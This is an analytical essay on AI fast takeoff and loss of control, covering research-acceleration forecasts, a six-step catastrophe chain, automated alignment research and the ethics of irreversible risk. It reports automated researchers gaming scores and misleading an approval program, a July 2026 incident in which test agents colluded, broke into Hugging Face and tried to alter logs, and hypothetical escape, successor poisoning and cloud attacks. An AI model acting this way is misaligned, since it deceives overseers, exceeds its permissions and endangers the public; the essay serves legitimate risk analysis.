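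An intelligence explosion requires the pace of research to keep rising because the AI keeps improving. A one-time doubling of the pace from AI assistance, though remarkable, would be followed by steady progress at the new rate. METR found that people were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

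Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound. We would expect to see such a year at the start of an explosion, but also if AI had made researchers more productive and $r$ were below 1.

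### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project responded most dramatically to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

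The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts considerably. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed the intelligence explosion in 2027. The Japanese article *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that the model the group released that December gave central dates of May 2031 for AI that could replace a company's programmers and July 2034 for superintelligence. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had moved his own central date for automated programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts barely moved in August, then jumped again in November.

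It would be unwise to put much weight on any one of these dates, although the group publishes its methods and it is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes. The forecasters had particular trouble deciding how to measure progress towards automation. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

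METR's result also surprised people who had expected fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%, and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either their forecasts were too conservative or METR's number is too high.

Mowshowitz is less certain than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it's only a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

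The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are using the wrong evidence, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend would have predicted. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, extrapolate METR's trend to suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

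Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. He uses little or no Anthropic data, and AI can speed up people who check its work every hour even if it can't finish a long project alone. But the 17-month calculation begins only when AI does all the research, so slow progress on long, messy tasks is a good reason to expect that point to come later.

Researchers at AI companies and universities disagree about this as well. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers and found that those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, while sceptics said companies have a reason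 to impress investors. Both could be true, and it is hard to know how typical these views are, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only these 25 agreed to take part.

The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on a warning sign in advance. One participant suggested watching for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff said they had passed that mark, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled.

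Most of these forecasts concern when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterwards. There is good reason to take a fast takeoff seriously, since most estimates of $r$ are above 1 and AI has apparently begun to speed up research at one company. But it is too early to call it the most likely outcome, because the calculations that lead to an explosion assume full automation and enough compute for experiments, and nobody outside the companies can yet check whether either is close.

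### What would settle the matter

Better estimates of $r$ would require figures that AI companies don't routinely publish. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running automated researchers. A company could learn more through internal experiments, for example by giving similar teams the same compute but different numbers of AI agents, and measuring how much more the teams with more agents achieve.

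Researchers could test whether compute is the bottleneck by trying the same ideas in training runs of many sizes. If the best ideas in small runs were usually the best in large ones, Whitfill and Wu's limit would matter much less. If the ranking kept changing as runs grew, automated researchers would have to wait for large experiments, as human researchers do.

Ord suggests that companies report how long each round of the loop takes, especially the main training and the later reinforcement learning. A fall from three months to three weeks would make a very fast explosion more plausible. If the time stayed at three months while models kept getting better, progress might still accelerate, but it would come in larger, less frequent steps, leaving time to test each new system.

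Everyone would also need a common way to measure progress. The same improvement can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. For example, if a chess program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. METR's measure of task length could even go to infinity just because an AI had become perfectly reliable at a fairly narrow set of tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed one alternative, which is to measure how well models predict text after their initial training. OpenAI published a record of its own models' results and asked other companies to do the same.

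Ord shows that a process can accelerate for a while and then fade, or the reverse, so no measurement over a limited period could prove that an explosion was under way. But if Anthropic's pace stayed at about twice its old rate through 2027 while its models kept taking over research work, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. If the pace doubled again without a matching increase in compute or staff, it would be much harder to argue that the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

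## Whether speed makes loss of control likelier and permanent

Even if AI research accelerates as much as Christiano fears, people won't necessarily lose control of the resulting AI. A superintelligent AI might lack the knowledge or means to cause a catastrophe, or be aligned well enough never to try. The case for ranking fast takeoff first among AI risks depends on these barriers failing and on people being unable to recover afterwards.

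### From capability to catastrophe

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the path to a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks something essential.
3. If it lacks something, it finds it out quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
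5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

"Control" here means the actions open to the AI, given its permissions, tools and physical access. "Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk would therefore count a catastrophe three months after the first superintelligence as slow, though it could still be part of a takeoff that lasted only months.

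The third and fourth conditions mostly determine how long the chain takes. An AI can find things out quickly by experimenting on software, because each attempt takes seconds and many copies can work at once, but testing materials or living things is slow. Gaining control is quick if one password is enough, and slow if a second person has to check the request or turn a physical key. The fifth condition adds no time, because Luuk treats an AI with enough knowledge and control as immediately able to act.

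The chain could hold, for example, in an attack on cloud computing. Suppose a misaligned AI tries to disable the computers that a country's banks and utilities rent from a cloud provider. It starts without details of the provider's defences, but it can probe them thousands of times an hour. If it breaks into the account of an administrator who can reconfigure every machine without anyone else's approval, it could shut them all down the same day.

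The AI might instead need something that doesn't exist yet, such as factories that build machines atom by atom, which Bostrom thought a superintelligence would find useful for almost any goal. It might produce a thousand designs in an afternoon, but it would have to make and measure samples to learn which ones worked. It could run some experiments in parallel, but others would have to wait for earlier results. The third condition fails, so the argument doesn't hold in this case. Luuk compares such an AI to Archimedes, who was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity without centuries of later observations.

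Bostrom expected a superintelligence to infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even correct theories need confirmation, and points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. This is a good point about scientific knowledge, but an AI trying to seize power could act on a theory that was probably right without waiting for confirmation. Some catastrophes might also need no new discoveries, because the dangerous machinery already exists and only a lock or a required approval prevents its use.

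Luuk illustrates the argument with a simulation in which an agent looks for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that the agent picks a useful one is

$$p = r + (1-r)\beta.$$

If a smarter agent is three times as likely as another to pick a useful hypothesis, it finds the next one three times as fast on average. When nearly all hypotheses are useful, both agents' chances are close to 1 and intelligence hardly helps. The smarter agent's advantage approaches the ratio of the two agents' values of $\beta$ when almost no hypotheses are useful. Luuk sets $\beta$ at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one, so the superintelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast. The table gives the average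 time each agent took to make every discovery it could. Physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, and "approvals" are compulsory delays before some important steps.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 |

These numbers follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. The ninefold limit comes from assuming that an ordinary agent chooses well a tenth of the time. An agent that chose almost entirely at random was up to 82 times slower than the superintelligent one, and nobody knows where human researchers fall on this scale. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems. It also holds the length of each test fixed, although better instruments might shorten later experiments.

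Luuk concludes that approvals slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. In the digital setting, they make it take almost five times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the ordinary agent. But the superintelligent agent's delay is shorter (41 units of time against 56), and it still finishes in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. The simulated agents also can't trick anyone into approving a step or bypass the approval. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting its access is ultimately futile and only alignment is left. He doubts that premise, because the AI would have to find the flaw, be in a position to exploit it, and finish before anyone responded.

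### Less time and less expertise

Safety engineers often describe control as a loop in which a controller receives information about a system, compares it with a picture of how the system works, and acts to keep the system within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this description to AI, though it leaves open whether the method would work for superintelligence. Control can fail because the information arrives late, the picture is wrong, or the action has no effect, and a fast takeoff could cause all three.

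The simplest problem is that test results arrive too late. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a model properly. If a new model arrives every six months, the company can finish testing each one long before the next. If a new model arrives every two weeks, each one is three generations old by the time its results are ready. The company could wait for the results before moving on, but it would lose most of the speed, and its competitors might not wait.

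Overseers could also come to understand the system less well. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. An engineer who has spent a year approving AI-written code may no longer understand it well enough to notice a serious mistake. AI could help check other AI, but no one yet knows how to do this reliably.

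A flaw could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. An AI that helps to build its successor might write its training data, choose its tests and judge the results. If the first AI is misaligned, it could "poison" the successor, as Chan and colleagues put it. Developers could go back to an older model if they noticed soon enough, but after several generations they might not know which model was the last they could trust.

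Finally, some defences can't keep up because they depend on slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. Slow physical work holds back whichever side needs more of it. In Luuk's chain this protects people, but with a contagious disease it would leave them exposed, because the defender usually needs more of it.

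How much speed raises the risk depends partly on which abilities AI gains first. With cyberattacks, unlike some other threats, AI can write a software fix as quickly as an attack, although organisations may still be slow to install it. Society would also have more time if AI became superhuman at only a few things first.

### Whether automated safety research could keep up

A fast takeoff would be less dangerous if AI sped up alignment research as much as everything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude models did the research.

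The experiment covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model, and wrote up the proposal as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks, and the copies shared what they learned before trying again.

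Chen and colleagues scored each method by the fraction of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They combined the results so that a method had to improve on every benchmark. They rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also kept one safety benchmark hidden to check whether a method had fixed the behaviour or only improved results on the visible tests.

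For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, to simulated conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. But in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for each human. Starting the AI from a human idea didn't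 improve its results.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles a takeoff, in which each AI would have to help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 chose its solutions using that same audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how close it came to matching Anthropic's training.

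Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so one that tried harder might avoid it more often.

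This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people have already found and can measure. A fast takeoff would probably also produce failures that nobody had a benchmark for. Some might appear only after an AI had been working for days, so testing each fix would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

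*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways automated alignment research could go wrong. The AI might sabotage the research. Humans and AI together might fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors that neither humans nor AI noticed, leading people to trust a system they shouldn't. The paper concentrates on this last possibility because important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. Such errors could occur even if no AI were dishonest. Speed makes this problem worse, since researchers tend to find subtle errors by returning to old results and trying to reproduce them, which takes time.

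### What could make the loss permanent

An AI that gained power over people might not keep it for ever. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that with AI of roughly human ability, a dominant institution could keep power and pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

It would first have to remember its goals exactly. Digital copies make this easy, because a system can compare several copies and use the majority version. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Comparing copies wouldn't remove a flaw that they all shared.

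The institution would also have to keep acting on those goals while it learned new things. When it faced a difficult decision, it could start up an unchanged copy of an early AI, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could keep copies all over the world to survive disasters. It could prevent rebellion by watching everyone closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution.

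Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a claim about what would be feasible, not what is likely. They also assume that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance and that somebody has solved alignment. A misaligned AI might have as much trouble keeping its successors loyal as people had keeping it loyal. That wouldn't necessarily help people, because power could pass from one AI to another.

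None of this requires a fast takeoff. Speed matters mainly because it makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, as Bostrom argued. Even with that advantage, the new ruler could start by making itself stable for a few decades and use that time to extend its rule, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, so it wouldn't need permanent security from the first day.

One objection is that people could contain an early, partial loss of control by disconnecting a data centre, cutting its power or, in the most drastic of Gruetzemacher's plans, shutting down whole electricity grids. Their success would depend partly on whether the AI could copy itself to computers elsewhere and keep running there. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might form hard-to-contain networks outside their developers' computers.

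But the escaped copies would still need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which people currently provide. To make its position permanent, an AI would have to replace those people with machines or keep them working for it through payment, deception or threats. Replacing them would mean building robots and factories, which is the kind of slow physical work that breaks Luuk's chain. An AI could therefore escape within days and still need years to become impossible to remove. The main exception is an AI that could kill everyone and didn't care whether its own machines kept running afterwards.

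Speed does more to make loss of control likely than to make it permanent. It leaves developers less time to test and repair AI systems, and rivals less time to reach agreements. Whether the loss is permanent depends on how long the AI still needs people and whether they use that time to stop it.

### What researchers have found so far

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. They classed a finding as "speculative", however striking, if the study had a serious weakness on any of these criteria.

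They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible":

- acting independently towards complex goals
- learning the wrong goal in training
- persuading people
- exploiting flaws in how developers give rewards
- resisting shutdown
- deceiving people strategically

The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, where several experiments had found models pretending to be aligned or scheming against their instructions. *Situational awareness*, an AI's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible", though this rating was the most sensitive to how strictly the studies were scored. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. This is a large gap, because replication is the ability that matters most for whether people could contain an escaped AI.

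"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance of a disaster. No study gave strong evidence that any of these properties was present, and none scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world. An AI might deceive people in an artificial test but not in real use, or it might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

The review deserves some trust because several of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and they still didn't find strong evidence. They also think their selection favoured studies with striking results. But the review covers models released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best systems. It doesn't cover takeoff speed or estimate how the eight properties would combine. It gives people who fear a sudden loss of control a reason to look further, but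 it doesn't show that today's AI systems could cause one.

### What the July incident shows about control

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 provides some of the realism that those studies lacked. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. They set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. People detected the attack, and OpenAI contained the agents. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also published reports that summer on incidents in their own cybersecurity tests.

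People who fear a sudden takeover are alarmed that the agents worked together and tried to hide evidence without being asked, and they expect later systems to be better at both. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that the agents were bad at hiding evidence and that ordinary precautions would have stopped them. Both readings fit what happened. In Luuk's chain, the agents gathered information and gained access quickly because those steps were entirely digital, but they never came close to the kind of control that could cause a catastrophe.

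The two sides disagree about whether detection and containment will improve as fast as the agents do. Companies could measure this by giving successive models the same opportunity to misbehave in a sealed network and recording how long monitors take to notice. If each generation were caught sooner, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would look justified. Oversight would be falling behind if detection took longer with each generation while new models arrived more often, even if every attempt so far had failed.

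Similar tests could show whether automated alignment research can be trusted. Researchers could plant subtle errors in alignment studies and see how many the AI and human reviewers missed, especially when they had little time. They could also take a model whose failures automated researchers had fixed, train it further on the hard tasks that companies normally use, and check whether the failures came back.

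Evidence about permanence is harder to get, because nobody can safely let an AI take over to see whether people could regain control. Uuk and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. But engineers could estimate how long data centres, power stations and chip factories would keep working without human staff, and how that changes as robots improve. Operators could also practise shutting down a large data centre while attackers tried to keep its software running elsewhere. If AI could soon do without human workers and these drills kept failing, it would be much harder to argue that people could recover from an early loss of control.

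## How much weight irreversibility deserves

Suppose two disasters would do the same harm in their first ten years, but people could recover from only one of them. The permanent one deserves more effort to prevent, both because its harm would continue after the other's had ended and because nobody could learn from the mistake and do better next time. The longer-lasting harm makes prevention worth more. The lost chance to learn mostly affects timing, because it can make waiting worthwhile even when going ahead looks like a good bet.

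### The value of what comes after

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would leave nobody alive to use that time.

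Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, that would make about $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting from impartial concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He also counted permanent stagnation, or a technologically advanced future with terrible flaws that nobody can repair, as existential catastrophes comparable in seriousness to extinction.

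This calculation counts people who may never exist, which many people object to. Bostrom also mentions reasons for preventing extinction that don't depend on counting them, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's view that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project. Such reasons make extinction worse than its death toll alone would, but they don't give a figure for how much worse.

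David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts Bostrom's kind of ethics for the sake of argument but disputes his arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he notes that people who warn of existential risk often think it is very high, perhaps 20% this century. If every later century is equally dangerous, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one, so surviving this century is worth less than Bostrom's figures suggest.

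If the risk is 20% in every century, a world that survives this century can expect about five centuries in total, including this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% therefore gains 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2% per century, survivors could expect fifty centuries. Cutting this century's risk by the same proportion, to 1.8%, would gain 0.2% of fifty centuries, which is also a tenth of a century. The gain is the same because a risk ten times higher makes the cut ten times larger but the expected future ten times shorter.

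They no longer cancel out if the danger is high now and falls sharply later, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
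| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

So the value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets would make the world that safe that soon. He doesn't expect a small colony on Mars to stop a superintelligent machine that could control all life on Earth.

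He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. This matters a lot here, because many people who rank sudden takeover as the top risk expect an aligned superintelligence to deal with most of the remaining dangers. The dangerous period might then end within decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI-run institution could survive for millions of years, which makes a long, stable future more plausible. But a cruel regime could use the same methods, so a stable future is worth a lot only if it is also good.

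Even a small chance that later centuries will be safe makes reducing risk now more valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. If there is an even chance that later risk will be 20% or 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about ten centuries, a hundred times Thorstad's figure for constant risk. If the safer future has only a 1% chance, the cut is worth about 0.3 centuries, and two-thirds of that value comes from the 1% possibility.

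### When small probabilities decide everything

Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else. Suppose a stranger offers to save $10^{30}$ lives in exchange for your savings. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you multiply the number of lives by even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he isn't, you should pay. Most people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. The same worry applies to Bostrom's argument, since he says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

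The worry doesn't apply to a risk of several per cent. Christiano's estimates of 4% over one year and 15% over three are far higher than the risks people routinely insure against. Risks that high also support a large effort even if we count only people alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million on average. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive now might be enough to justify some work on existential risk.

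One researcher's work might have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a takeover, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss it, because many small contributions can add up to a substantial change, as votes do in an election. It is more worrying if most of the value of preventing a takeover comes from an unlikely future, as in the example with a 1% chance of lasting safety. People who put sudden takeover first would do better to base their case on people alive today and on futures they consider reasonably likely.

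The estimates may also be wrong. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the true risk from misaligned AI could be zero. Bostrom answers that even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a lion in it. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful, but an even better reason to find out whether the risk is real.

### The value of finding out first

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision. If a government builds on a wilderness and later learns that the land was more valuable intact, it can't restore what it destroyed, but if it waits, it can still build later. The *option value* of waiting is the value of keeping that choice open until the government knows more. Waiting has this value even if the government isn't averse to risk.

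The same reasoning applies to a new AI system. Suppose deploying it now brings an immediate benefit of 10. There is a 90% chance that it later proves safe and brings another 100, and a 10% chance that it proves unsafe and does 1,000 in harm unless people can undo the deployment. A developer who waits gives up the immediate 10 but learns whether the system is safe before deciding whether to deploy it.

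| Choice | If safe (90%) | If unsafe (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to undo it | 110 | −990 | 0 |
| Wait, find out, then decide | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Deploy now, and undo it free of charge if unsafe | 110 | 10 | 100 |

If the developer can undo the deployment, waiting only loses the immediate benefit. If the developer can't undo it, waiting is better by 90. Waiting can be better even when deploying now has a positive expected value. With a 4% chance that the system is unsafe, deploying now is worth 66 on average and waiting is worth 96. In this example, waiting is better whenever that chance is above 1%.

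All of this assumes that people can learn whether the system is safe by waiting. If they can find out only by deploying it, a developer who waits faces the same gamble later, without the immediate 10. Deploying later is worth −10 on average, so the developer would do better never to deploy, which is worth 0. Deploying now is also worth 0, so waiting no longer has any advantage.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. If a test approves every safe system, waiting is worth 40 when the test catches half of the unsafe ones and nothing when it catches only one in ten. A small trial could also help. If it always revealed whether the system was safe, and caused a loss of 50 when the system was unsafe, running the trial first would be worth 85 on average.

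The value of delaying AI depends heavily on how good the tests are. Tests of behaviour wouldn't expose an AI planning Bostrom's treacherous turn, so waiting for the results of more such tests would achieve little. Delay would still be useful if researchers used the time to develop better tests, such as ways to examine a model's internal workings.

People also have more to learn than whether an AI is safe. Bostrom thinks they may be deeply confused about what would make the future good, and that preserving their ability to find out and change course is therefore very valuable. A regime that enforced today's values forever would remove that ability even if it never physically harmed anyone.

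### Irreversible costs on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) applies the idea of option value to government regulation. He argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. For possible catastrophes, he recommends special precautions against the worst outcomes. Both recommendations would apply to a sudden AI takeover, because it would be irreversible and catastrophic.

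But precautions cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forward. Someone who spends the afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project by five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil during those years. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both the project and the delay.

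Sunstein thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean either that keeping options open is worth some sacrifice or that some losses are different in kind. Nothing can really replace an extinct species, for example, though this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable. The permanent loss of human self-government seems to be the same kind of loss. That is a reason not to treat it as just another large harm, but it doesn't settle how much people should sacrifice to prevent it.

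### Lives lost while waiting

Delaying superintelligence could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because people will also die without it. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old.

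People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If their risk of dying stayed at a healthy 20-year-old's level, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

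That comparison leaves out the possibility of waiting until superintelligence is safer. When Bostrom adds it, the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^{*} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + s},$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and $s$ measures how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table shows what this means for starting risks of 15% and 50%.

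| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 15% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 1.9 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it improves very quickly, because the work is soon done.

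The model probably overstates the harm of delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people each year. The world's actual rate is roughly 0.75%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. At the lower rate, someone facing a 15% risk that falls by a fifth each year should wait about seven years instead of two.

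The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. If superintelligence would immediately prevent nearly all deaths, and we count only deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. If we also count future lives, using Bostrom's 2013 figure of $10^{16}$, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. That year he called even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future at stake. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

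Delay has a downside even for people who care mainly about the distant future, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI and suggests that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more, so the people who decide when to launch might take a larger risk than would be best for everyone.

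A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom imagines leaders who favour superintelligence in principle but decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives, or a worldwide ban that leaves nowhere for development to continue. By his 2013 definition, never reaching advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. But a ban is usually easier to reverse than a takeover, because it leaves people alive and able to change their minds unless its enforcers become too powerful to remove.

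Bostrom concludes that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so a month's pause then would achieve more than one now. This fits the economics of option value well, since it delays the decision until people can learn the most. But it requires the finished system to be safe to study, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside a company before it deployed anything. Running the system at all might then be the irreversible step, and a pause before deployment would come too late.

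### One deployment or all of them

One possible alternative to these calculations is a *precautionary principle*, which is roughly a rule against choosing a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, that which policies this rule excludes depends on which choices people consider together.

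Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and companies want to deploy 50 systems that each carry a 0.1% chance. Each system passes if judged separately, but together they carry a risk of nearly 5%, so the government should forbid the set. The principle doesn't settle which way of judging is right. Vredenburgh says the principle may even require deploying a single system with a small risk and large benefits, perhaps in medicine.

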